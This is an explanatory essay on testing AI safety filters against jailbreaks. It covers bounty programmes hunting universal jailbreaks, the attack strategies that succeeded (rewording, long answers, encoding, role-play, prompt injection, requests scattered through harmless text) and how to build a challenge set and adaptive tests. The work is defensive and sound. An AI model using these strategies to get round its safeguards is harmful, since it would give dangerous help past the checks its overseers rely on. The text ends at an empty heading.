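The attack type that is hardest to stop can differ between filters, so some developers define their hardest test by what an attack achieves instead of how it works. They pay people to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed harmful answers to most or all questions in a domain. Developers call this red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to break it as an attacker would.

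### A novice who needs many answers

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's filters are meant to stop someone without scientific training who wants to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. An AI model would help this person a great deal only if it met three conditions. Its answers would have to be reliable, because a novice can't check them. They would also have to be detailed and specific. And the model would have to answer the vast majority of the person's questions, because the work has many steps. A universal jailbreak meets all three conditions, while a jailbreak that works on one question doesn't help the novice with the next step.

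The number of steps greatly affects an attacker's chance of success. Sharma and colleagues' simple model assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the attacker needs a detailed answer at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing ten steps is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, and partial information is sometimes enough, so they present the model only as an illustration.

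An attacker who needs help with just one step has a 60% chance under the same assumptions. The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks is therefore weaker when the attacker is an expert who lacks a single piece of knowledge. For biology, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places a novice pursuing a known pathogen at one risk level and an expert pursuing a new one at the next. OpenAI worries less about a single answer getting past one layer of defence in the novice's case, because it expects the novice to need repeated help. In cybersecurity, it prioritises attacks that work broadly, but also tracks failures on a single task if they would enable an important step towards severe harm.

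### Why narrower jailbreaks can remain

A universal jailbreak is "hardest" in the sense that it is hard for the attacker to find, whereas a resistant spore is hard to kill. Any jailbreak that gets a model to answer all ten of a tester's questions also gets it to answer at least one, so if no jailbreak could get even one answer, there could be no universal jailbreak. A hardest-case test would need the converse, that if there is no universal jailbreak then no jailbreak can get even one answer, and this doesn't follow.

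A manufacturer would make the same mistake by putting ten indicators in a load and failing the cycle only if all ten grew, since the cycle would pass even if nine grew.

A filter can let many harmful answers through even if testers find no universal jailbreak. Suppose testers try 100 strategies on ten questions, and each strategy has an independent 50% chance of getting a harmful answer to each question. The chance that a given strategy works on all ten is 1 in 1,024, so the testers would probably find no universal jailbreak, but they would still collect about 500 harmful answers. In practice, a strategy that works on one question is more likely to work on others, so universal jailbreaks are more common than this calculation suggests.

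### The 2025 trial

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier. The output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. The researchers recruited testers through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties (programmes that pay people for reporting security flaws). They invited 405 of 800 applicants and estimate that 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

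The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate comes from usage logs calibrated against the testers' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

Each tester tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions with one strategy. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions their strategy got answered, and the programme paid out $95,000 in total. Sharma and colleagues collected responses from a model without safety training and turned them into a checklist of key information for each question. A language model then scored each jailbroken answer against the checklist. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safety training.

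For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. A real novice would get no such feedback and would have to judge the answers without the relevant expertise.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half detail, excluding one that the researchers discounted because it exploited a fault in the deployment. Nine reports answered more than six. At the stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five questions, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

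Testers found no universal jailbreak, but they did find narrower jailbreaks that produced half-detail answers to each of the ten questions. Over 30 reports contained such an answer to the easiest question, and four contained one to the most resistant. By pooling their work, testers could therefore have assembled half-detail answers to all ten.

### Rewording, long answers and the grader

The most successful reports mainly used two technically simple strategies. One was to reword the harmful request so that it looked harmless. The other was to get the model to write a very long answer, which covered more points on the checklist because of its length. If the unguarded model's answers cover eight points on average, an answer passes if it covers four, no matter how much irrelevant material it also contains.

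The successful reports did not include well-known universal jailbreaks that work on models without classifiers. A developer who had chosen the hardest attack by its technical sophistication, or by its past success against such models, could easily have left out the two strategies that worked best.

This doesn't prove that rewording had the highest miss rate, because testers chose which attacks to try and Sharma and colleagues don't report how often testers tried each type. Rewording may appear often in the best reports partly because many people used it. The two strategies also succeeded partly by exploiting the grader. Sharma and colleagues think that many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than the unguarded model's, and conclude that the scoring was the weakest part of the system. Similarly, if the growth medium in a spore test is contaminated after the run, the laboratory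 sees growth even though the steriliser may have killed every spore.

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random 10% of the prompts from the programme on several versions of the system, and the results show how much the attacks damaged the questions.

| System | Attack success rate | Share of the safety-trained model's rate |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% | – |
| Safety training only | About 14% | 100% |
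| Safety training and input classifier | 2% | 14% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% | 4% |

Even the model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only 16% of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably because testers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the classifiers. The miss rate is therefore better estimated by dividing the 0.5% success rate by the safety-trained model's 14%, which gives roughly 4% rather than 0.5%.

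### A public test with a different outcome

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public challenge to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the attacks, somewhat less than in the first trial. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days.

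Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak and that another had a borderline one, because it required feeding in parts of an answer and making substantial changes for some questions. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods didn't meet the contest's definition of universal. Whether a method is universal matters for estimating how easily someone else could reuse it, but matters less for estimating harm, since an attacker who has every answer has little reason to care whether they all came from one strategy.

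The most successful strategies here included encoding, role-play, replacing harmful words with innocent ones, and prompt injection. The best reports in the first trial relied on rewording and length. This difference is a reason not to assume that the winning strategy from one test is the hardest case for the next. It isn't a clear example of rank reversal, because the two tests also differed in their questions and grading, and probably in their classifiers.

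### Four later systems

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further testing at Anthropic found two weaknesses in using separate input and output classifiers. Some attacks got a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through harmless text. Others made the model disguise its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could interpret it without seeing the question. An output classifier that reads only the answer is poorly suited to catching these.

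Cunningham and colleagues therefore tried a whole-exchange filter, which reads the request and the answer together. They then put a filter that needed less computation in front of it, so that the whole-exchange filter checked only suspicious exchanges. The final, production-grade version replaced the front filter with a probe that reads the guarded model's internal activity, and combined the probe's score with the whole-exchange filter's.

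Testers again looked for a single strategy, this time against eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail. This threshold is more useful than universality alone because it also includes attacks that fall slightly short of universal.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty programme |
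|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 at half detail |
| Whole-exchange filter | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 at half detail |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at full detail |
| Production-grade filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None at half detail |

The discovery rate falls from the first system to the last, but the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference. The last column also mixes two standards. For the two-stage filter, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. An attack could still have gotten it to answer all of them in half as much detail.

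The systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference for the first two systems, because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. For the two-stage filter, they also changed the questions and how they paid testers. The table is reasonable evidence that the later filters are harder to break, but we can't tell from it precisely how much harder.

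#### Discovery times

The reported discovery times are even harder to compare. For the separate classifiers, testers took an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks. The one universal jailbreak against the whole-exchange filter took 100 hours. For the two-stage filter, the average was 33 hours, but this covers high-risk vulnerabilities, which are easier to achieve than universal jailbreaks. The single vulnerability in the production-grade filter took 30 hours. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as the highest *minimum* discovery time of any system, meaning that every other system had at least one vulnerability that someone found faster.

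These times also exclude the testers who failed. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production-grade filter, and only one found a high-risk vulnerability. At that rate, it would take about 58 people working 30 hours each to find one. This should not reassure a developer whose product has millions of users, because an attacker who succeeds can share the method, though it might reassure a developer worried about a single attacker.

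#### Experts outside the programme

The bounty programme's result for the two-stage filter depended on who took part. The programme logged 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak that gave full detail. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

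Testers' skill has no measure equivalent to a spore's D-value, and the number of hours or attempts is a poor guide to it. As with a challenge set, an old filter with known universal jailbreaks offers a partial check. If the same testers can't find those jailbreaks without hints, their failure to find one in the new filter is weak evidence that none exists.

### Capability lost under attack

A disguised request may get past a filter and still produce a poor answer, because the model has to decode the request and disguise its reply while solving the problem. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect for two such attacks on Claude Opus 4, using GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult four-choice science questions. Guessing would get 25% right, so the last column corrects for guessing.

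| Condition | Accuracy | Accuracy corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 74.2% | 66% |
| First attack | 32.3% | 10% |
| Second attack | 49% | 32% |

After the correction, the first attack leaves the model with about 15% of its original ability on this test, and the second leaves it with about half. A novice would also have trouble telling the correct answers from the wrong ones.

The hardest attack to block may therefore not be the most harmful. In this invented example, heavy disguise gets past the filter three times as often as light rewording, but produces half as many usable answers.

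| Attack | Miss rate | Usable share of the answers that get through | Usable answers per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy disguise | 30% | 10% | 30 |
| Light rewording | 10% | 60% | 60 |

Heavy disguise is still the right choice for a hardest-case test of the filter, because the dominance premise is about miss rates. But a developer who blocks only that attack addresses the smaller of the two risks. The gap between the risks is larger for a process with many steps, where the novice needs several correct answers in a row.

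OpenAI uses both measures to judge how severe a jailbreak is, checking first how much forbidden behaviour the attack unlocks and then, if it unlocks any, how much capability the model loses. Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met these criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added mitigations for them.

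Capability loss is an unreliable defence. The two attacks that Cunningham and colleagues measured reduced capability by very different amounts, and the researchers expect attackers to find others that reduce it less. A more capable model may also handle a disguise with little loss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that a more capable system can be easier to attack if the attacker and the model communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model doesn't understand. Upgrading the model could therefore make heavy disguise the more harmful attack in the example above, even if the filter and its miss rates stayed the same.

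### Refusals as the price of overkill

The prototype in the 2025 trial refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues had deliberately put robustness first, and they describe the refusal rate as impractical. Later versions refused far less traffic.

| System | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | 440,000 |
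| Improved version, same rules on forbidden content | About 1.74% | 17,400 |
| Improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 3,800 |
| Separate classifiers, as retested in 2026 | 0.073% | 730 |
| Whole-exchange filter | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage filter | 0.036% | 360 |
| Production-grade filter | 0.050% | 500 |

The figures measure slightly different things. The 0.38-point increase corresponds to about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant. The production-grade figure comes from a month of shadow deployment, a trial in which the filter ran on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in parallel with the live service. None of this affects the main comparison, since the prototype refused hundreds of times as much traffic as any of the last four systems.

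The testers therefore spent 4,720 hours, without finding a universal jailbreak, attacking a filter that nobody could have deployed. Manufacturers who use the half-cycle method test a milder setting than they use in production, but this trial used a stricter setting than the usable versions. Sharma and colleagues tested the improved versions automatically, and the chemical-weapons version blocked over 95% of 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques left out of its training augmentation, compared with 14% for the model alone. They also replayed the trial's attacks against the improved version with the same rules, but warned that the result might not be representative because the testers had designed those attacks for a different filter.

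A better filter can reduce both misses and refusals, which changing a threshold can't do. Similarly, a manufacturer whose product can't withstand a longer steam cycle may do better with a different sterilant. The whole-exchange filter refused about half as much ordinary traffic as the separate classifiers and had about half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. It had more information because it evaluated the question and answer together.

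As models have become more capable, some developers have moved back towards overkill. Anthropic tuned the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, so cautiously that they catch some harmless requests, and reported that they activate in fewer than 5% of sessions. Users are affected less than that percentage suggests, because a less capable model answers instead. The safeguards cover most biology and chemistry requests, as well as cybersecurity. Anthropic says it made the coverage this wide partly because it is concerned about well-resourced attackers in biology, for whom the argument about novices doesn't hold.

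OpenAI's figures show a similar trade-off. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also blocked 4.7% of harmless biology requests, up from 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Biologists are a small share of users, so a refusal rate averaged over ordinary traffic can hide most of this overblocking.

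### How long an expert needs

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models before and after release, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, using requests related to biological misuse. The first took ten minutes, because a publicly known technique worked on it. The second took over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

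The institute also found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, including the best defended. Its experts got answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. So when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, that is better evidence that one is hard to find than that none exists. Both Anthropic and OpenAI accept this. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model based on deep learning, and Anthropic aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

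The 40-fold increase comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. Other types of harmful request were often much easier to get answered, and within a single area the institute found some that the model answered without any jailbreak. *State of Jailbreaks*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking took about ten minutes for requests outside the areas companies have concentrated on, and that recent models from different providers took between 30 minutes and five hours to jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is universal only within a domain, so a developer who reports finding none for biology has not shown that none exists for fraud or cyberattacks.

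Expert hours are also becoming a less useful measure of effort as attackers automate the search. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers have begun to measure their own searches in computing time. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips to look for universal jailbreaks before releasing GPT-5.6. It reports 200,000 for GPT-6 Astra, but that figure covers only one part of the search and excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so OpenAI may not have searched less.

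#### A narrow jailbreak with large consequences

The launch of Claude Fable 5 showed that a search for universal jailbreaks can leave a model open to attack. Before the launch, an external bounty programme had found none in over 1,000 hours, though the UK institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. Within days of the launch, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. The Commerce Department then barred all foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic suspended all public access.

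Anthropic described the flaw as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", and its severity remains disputed. If Anthropic was right, the jailbreak was consistent with the bounty programme's main result, which concerned universal jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak may matter more in cybersecurity than in the weapons scenario that motivated the universal criterion, because one working exploit can be enough to do damage.

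Anthropic restored access after adding new safeguards and called for a shared industry standard for judging how severe a jailbreak is. When it published a draft framework, it noted that no agreed one existed. Until there is one, a developer can make bounty results more useful by publishing how many questions each attack got the model to answer and how detailed the answers were. If the developer reports only that nobody found a universal jailbreak, readers can't distinguish an attack that got answers to seven of eight questions from one that got none.

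## Building a challenge set with a hard case for each way of failing

A bounty programme leaves the choice of attacks to its testers, so a weakness that none of them tries stays hidden. A tester can cover a filter's weaknesses more evenly by building a challenge set in five steps:

1. List the ways the filter can fail.
2. For each one, choose the known attack that is hardest to stop.
3. Add plain harmful requests and easy attacks.
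4. Add attempts sampled from real misuse.
5. Have skilled people and automated tools attack the filter, adjusting to how it responds.

### Five ways to fail

| Way of failing | What goes wrong | Attack type to start with |
|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise the content | The filter reads all the text but misjudges what it means | Rewording, or a language the filter handles badly |
| Never sees it whole | Each piece looks harmless by itself | A request split into parts or spread over several turns |
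| Lacks context | The text is harmful only in light of something the filter does not read | An answer that makes sense only beside its question |
| Runs out of length | The harmful part lies beyond the text the filter can take in | A long conversation or document |
| Is wrongly connected to the model | Text bypasses the filter, or its verdict has no effect | Plain harmful requests sent by every route into the product |

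The list starts from the filter's weaknesses because the hardest attack type differs between filters. Attacks that exploit the same weakness are more likely to stay in the same order of difficulty, since any change that reduces the weakness should affect all of them.

To fill a row, the tester runs several candidate attacks against the filter and keeps the one with the highest miss rate, or the top two if sampling error could explain the difference between them. Published results for a similar filter can suggest candidates. For example, Wang and colleagues found that filters had trouble recognising requests in Bengali and even more trouble stopping adaptive conversations.

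Some failures need two causes at once, like the bacterium that passed through a membrane only when it was suspended in one particular drug. Five ways of failing make only ten pairs, so all of them can be tried. One such pair is a reworded request late in a long conversation.

### A panel of viruses

Makers of biological drugs already test with panels. They produce these drugs in living cells, which can carry viruses, and past contaminations have involved viruses that nobody suspected. The European Medicines Agency, EMA, publishes an international guideline on the problem, ICH Q5A(R2). A manufacturer following it builds a small copy of the purification process in a separate laboratory, adds a large amount of virus, and measures how much each step removes or inactivates. The guideline generally asks for at least three viruses with differing characteristics. These are some of the viruses it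 lists:

| Virus | Diameter | Outer envelope | Resistance to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murine leukaemia virus | 80–110 nm | Yes | Low |
| Pseudorabies virus | 120–200 nm | Yes | Medium |
| Reovirus 3 | 60–80 nm | No | Medium |
| Parvoviruses | 18–24 nm | No | Very high |

According to the guideline, a virus's resistance depends on the treatment. Manufacturers can therefore use parvovirus as a single worst case only when validating filters that remove viruses by size. A membrane that holds back a 20-nanometre particle also holds back larger ones. Chromatography, which separates substances by how they stick to a material, has no such order of difficulty, because how well it removes a virus can depend on very specific properties of that virus.

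The guideline also distinguishes viruses by their purpose in the test. "Relevant" viruses are ones the manufacturer has found or expects to find in the cells or materials. If a relevant virus won't grow well enough in the laboratory, a close relative can replace it. For relevant viruses and their substitutes, the process has to remove substantially more virus than the manufacturer estimates is present. Other viruses are included only for their variety, to check how the process would handle an unexpected one. The guideline sets no target for these, because there is no known amount of contamination to compare them with.

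Someone testing a filter could make the same distinction. They would set a maximum miss rate for each attack type that appears in the developer's logs. They would use the attacks included for variety to find where the filter is weak, and a poor result on one would be worth investigating even if nobody has yet used that attack.

Viruses that a laboratory adds may behave differently from viruses that arrive naturally. Concentrated stocks, for example, can form clumps, which are easier to filter out but harder to inactivate. Jailbreaks written for a test may also be more alike than real ones. If one person writes them all from the same template, the filter's miss rate on them will be weak evidence of how often it misses other people's attempts.

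### The most penetrating particle size

Air filters have the most trouble stopping medium-sized particles. Air molecules knock very small particles into the fibres, a process called diffusion. Large particles hit a fibre because they are too wide to slip past it or too heavy to follow the air around it. According to *Electrospun Nanofibre Filtration Media to Protect against Biological or Nonbiological Airborne Particles*, most air filters are weakest somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5 microns, where none of these mechanisms works well.

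A simplified model shows why the peak lies in the middle. Suppose the share of particles of diameter d nanometres that gets through is

P = e^−(150/d + 0.015d)

The first term represents diffusion, which weakens as particles grow, and the second represents the mechanisms that catch large particles. Their sum is smallest at d = √(150/0.015) = 100.

| Diameter | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| 20 nm | 0.04% |
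| 50 nm | 2.4% |
| 100 nm | 5.0% |
| 200 nm | 2.4% |
| 500 nm | 0.04% |

A manufacturer who tested only the two extremes would report a worst case of 0.04%, but the true worst case is over 100 times higher. High-efficiency filters are therefore rated at the most penetrating particle size, which ISO (2011) puts at 0.12 to 0.25 microns for most glass-fibre filters.

A moderately disguised request may be the hardest for a safety filter to catch. A lightly reworded request still contains much of what the filter recognises, while a heavily encoded one looks so unusual that the filter may block it for that reason alone. A tester should therefore include moderate levels of disguise as well as the extremes.

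#### When the assumed worst case is wrong

Knowing the mechanism is not enough to work out exactly which particle size penetrates a filter most. When the US agency NIOSH designed its certification test for respirators, researchers thought this size was between 100 and 400 nanometres for most fibrous filters. But *Nanoparticle Penetration through NIOSH-approved N95 Filtering-facepiece Respirators* (Rengasamy, Verbofsky and colleagues, 2007) reports a size of about 40 nanometres for five models of N95 mask. These masks use electrically charged fibres, and the most penetrating size depends on the filter's charge, the particles' charge and the speed of the air.

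On average, 1.4% to 5.2% of 40-nanometre particles got through, depending on the model. In a test similar to the official one, 0.6% to 1.2% got through. The limit for an N95 mask is 5%, and two models exceeded it, but by too little to rule out chance.

NIOSH meant its test to be harder on masks than any workplace, so that a mask would perform at least as well in use. Rengasamy, Miller and Eimer (2010), in *Evaluation of the Filtration Performance of NIOSH-Approved N95 Filtering Facepiece Respirators*, found that three to eight times as much ordinary room air dust got through as the official method indicated for its test particles. Much of the gap came from the instrument. When they counted the official test particles individually, the measured amount getting through rose two- to sixfold.

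The official instrument measures scattered light, which for such small particles rises with the sixth power of their diameter. A 40-nanometre particle scatters about 180,000 times less light than a 300-nanometre one, so the instrument barely registers the particles that get through most easily. A judge that can't read disguised answers has the same fault, because it misses the successes of the best-disguised attacks. To avoid this in their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues had a language model turn disguised answers into plain English before grading them.

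The official type of test still ranked the five masks in a consistent order. A challenge set can likewise be good enough to choose between two filters even if it badly underestimates how much each one misses.

### Plain requests and real misuse

Plain harmful requests belong in the set because many people who misuse a model will not bother with a jailbreak, and filters miss some of these requests. One version of Llama Guard missed 28% of them in the test by Yang and colleagues. Plain requests also provide the baseline for measuring how much each jailbreak raises the miss rate.

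The set also needs harmless requests, including some that resemble harmful ones. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, give the example of someone asking how to stab a balloon to make it pop. Blocking that question is clearly a mistake. They contrast it with a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly so the user can learn the warning signs. Developers could reasonably disagree about whether to block that request, so it is a poor test of false refusals.

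Public collections of harmful requests represent real misuse poorly. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues note that these collections typically hold only 100 to 500 prompts, mostly short, repetitive, in English and limited to one turn. They suggest drawing on records of real conversations.

A developer's own records are even better, but the most obvious one, the log of blocked requests, omits the attacks that the filter missed. Suppose attackers make 900 attempts of type X and 100 of type Y, and the filter blocks 95% of X and 20% of Y. The log will contain 855 attempts of type X and 20 of type Y, even though 80 of the 125 missed attempts are type Y.

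| | Type X | Type Y | Y's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Blocked | 855 | 20 | 2% |
| Missed | 45 | 80 | 64% |

Type Y makes up 64% of the misses but only 2% of the log, so a tester who sampled the log would get very few examples of the filter's main weakness.

Sampling all traffic at random removes this bias but finds few harmful conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read 100,000 to find about ten. A practical compromise is to run a second, different filter over the traffic at a very low threshold and have people review what it flags. This still overlooks anything that both filters miss, so it helps to add cases from user reports and investigations of banned accounts.

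### Attacks that would have failed anyway

If the spores on a strip were already dead, the strip will show no growth even if the steriliser failed. Similarly, a jailbreak can fail without the filter stopping it, because its disguise has garbled the request or because the model can't interpret it. The tester therefore needs a positive control, a run without the filter in which the attack should succeed.

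Sharma and colleagues used such a control when assembling their automated tests, discarding prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without safety training.

Dead attempts can make a filter look much better than it is. Suppose a filter lets through 5 of 500 attempts, an apparent miss rate of 1%. If 350 of the attempts were dead and all five misses were live, the filter missed 5 of 150 live attempts, or 3.3%.

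An attack that fails once may still work, because a model's answers vary from run to run. An attack that works 30% of the time fails on the first try 70% of the time, but fails ten times in a row less than 3% of the time. If an attack works on the model without safety training but the deployed model refuses it, the attack can be used to test an input filter but not an output filter.

#### Damage from the test itself

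Under EMA's guideline, laboratories should measure how much virus dies from handling alone, such as dilution or storage, so that they don't credit those losses to the process. Test software can similarly weaken jailbreaks without producing an error message. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found that mishandling the spaces in a prompt cut one automated attack's success rate by 28%. On one model, the same attack succeeded 71% to 85% of the time across several reasonable set-ups, but only 47% of the time without the usual system message.

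A tester can catch such damage by rerunning each attack on a fixed reference model before every validation and checking that the attack's success rate has not dropped.

Harmless requests in the same disguise are another useful control. If a filter blocks 90% of encoded harmful requests and 88% of encoded questions about the weather, it is reacting to the encoding. The filter may still stop that attack, but the result gives little reason to expect it to recognise the same harmful content in another form.

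### Measuring the response to stronger attacks

A pass at one attack strength does not show how close the filter came to failing. A tester can try several strengths and plot the results against strength, as pharmacologists plot a drug's effect against its dose. Strength might mean the number of attempts, the number of turns, the length of the conversation or the capability of the model writing the attacks.

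In this example, two filters each miss 1% of single attempts. Filter P always misses the same one request in 100 and never misses the others. Filter Q has a 1% chance of missing each attempt, independently of the others.

| Attempts per request | Requests that get past P at least once | Requests that get past Q at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1% | Over 99.9% |

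A test with one attempt per request can't tell the filters apart, although a persistent attacker would get almost everything past Q.

The points between the extremes matter too. EMA's guideline calls for at least one measurement between the start of an inactivation step and its minimum duration, because viruses often die quickly at first and then slowly. Extrapolating from the early decline would predict far too few survivors. Similarly, a filter's miss rate may rise slowly with conversation length and then jump once the conversation exceeds the filter's input limit.

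A good curve also extends far enough to show the attack succeeding. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences for image classifiers, recommends continuing it until the attack succeeds 100% of the time. With images this must eventually happen, because an attacker who may change every pixel can replace the picture with a different one.

Tests on text need a different end point, because unlimited rewording can turn a harmful request into a harmless one. The tester can relax the filter's threshold in stages until it blocks nothing. Attack success should then rise to the rate measured without a filter. If that rate was 60% but success stops rising at 35%, something other than the filter is stopping attacks, and the earlier results overstated the filter's effect.

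### When a weaker attack beats a stronger one

Researchers who tested image classifiers learned to look for results that should be impossible. Their strongest attacks used the gradient to calculate which small change to each pixel would most increase the classifier's error, made that change and repeated. Some defences made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. The attacks then failed, and the defences seemed robust even though images that fooled them still existed.

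In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. With attacks designed to work around this effect, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. They also listed signs that a defence relies on obfuscated gradients, and these signs have close equivalents in tests of safety filters.

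| Warning sign with images | Equivalent for a safety filter |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | A single-turn attack beats an attacker allowed up to ten turns |
| An attacker without access to the model beats one with access | Testers who know nothing about the filter beat testers who know how it works |
| Random changes succeed where a directed search fails | Random rewordings beat an optimised search |
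| A larger limit on changes does not increase success | A thousand attempts achieve no more than ten |
| Unlimited changes do not reach 100% success | Success stays below the unfiltered rate after the filter is off |

In each of the first four rows, the stronger attacker could copy the weaker one, so if it does worse, its attack is not working properly. This applies only to attacks that are nested in this way, so a fixed, heavy disguise may well succeed less often than a moderate one.

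A lack of improvement is a reason to investigate, though sometimes the investigation shows that the filter is sound. Filter P would show the fourth warning sign because it withstands repeated attempts. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests running a new attack against a defence that is known to be broken, or that the tester has broken deliberately. If the attack gets past a deliberately weakened version of P but not the working one, it probably fails because P is strong, not because the attack is weak.

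The guide also recommends doubling the number of search steps to confirm that success has stopped rising, but this check can mislead. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) ran a standard image attack for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes. The runs tended to level off too early, and a version that adjusted its own step size found more successful attacks almost every time. A flat curve therefore shows only that one search has stopped improving, which is a reason to try a different kind of attack. The guide points out that running several nearly identical attacks adds little.

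### Attackers who know the filter

Fixed prompts are no longer enough for a convincing test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recommend testing with attackers, including people, who adapt to the defence. In their study, such attackers broke 12 published defences, most of them over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero for most of the defences.

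*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the attacker knows the defence's rules and the tester also compares the defended system's usefulness with that of an undefended one. Sharma and colleagues likewise described their system's architecture to the people attacking it. Giving attackers this knowledge makes the test harder than most real attacks, and the result stays valid if the design later leaks.

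*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) compares three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first uses fixed material and knows nothing about the defence. The second reuses material optimised against a different system. The third can query the defended system for up to ten rounds and refine its attack for each defence. The paper concerns hidden instructions aimed at AI agents, but the same comparison would work equally well for jailbreaks.

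Suppose a filter misses 2% of fixed attacks, 9% of attacks borrowed from another system and 40% of adaptive ones. Its protection then depends heavily on attackers not having practised against it, and may fade as they practise. If the fixed attacks had succeeded most often instead, the tester should suspect a fault in the adaptive search, for the reason given in the table of warning signs.

The fixed set remains useful because testers can rerun it exactly, whereas adaptive results depend on who took part. Testers should add successful adaptive attacks to the fixed set. The developer will also want to train the filter on them, but testing with those same attacks would then overstate its robustness. One solution is to divide the new attacks by method, train on some methods and save the others for testing. If variants of one method went into both groups, the test would mostly measure how well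 the filter had memorized its training attacks.

### The 128-token fault

In the 2025 bounty trial, one report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software. The output classifier flagged harmful answers correctly, but participants could receive up to 128 more tokens (roughly 100 English words) after the flag.

A test of the classifier alone would have recorded a success each time, because its classification was correct. Sharma and colleagues reasonably left the report out of their assessment of the classifiers, but someone validating the product should count it, since a user receives the extra text whichever component is at fault. Sharma and colleagues too conclude that testers should attack the deployment as well as the classifiers.

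Testers can look for such faults with little effort and without harmful material. The developer sets the filter to flag a harmless, made-up phrase. Testers send the phrase by every route the product offers, such as a typed message, an attached document, an image or a web page that the model reads. They also have the model write the phrase in its answer, and count how many tokens reach the user after the flag. They should repeat the test with the filter overloaded or offline, because some systems let everything through when a filter doesn't respond in time.

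The harder attacks should go through the complete product too, because two layers may miss the same requests. EMA's guideline similarly warns that two purification steps that work in the same way may achieve less together than the sum of their log reductions, because a virus that survives the first may be unusually resistant to the second. Under the guideline, a step that achieves less than one log also doesn't count unless the manufacturer can justify including it. So a filter that misses more than 10% of an attack type would normally get no credit against it.

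### The UK institute's five steps

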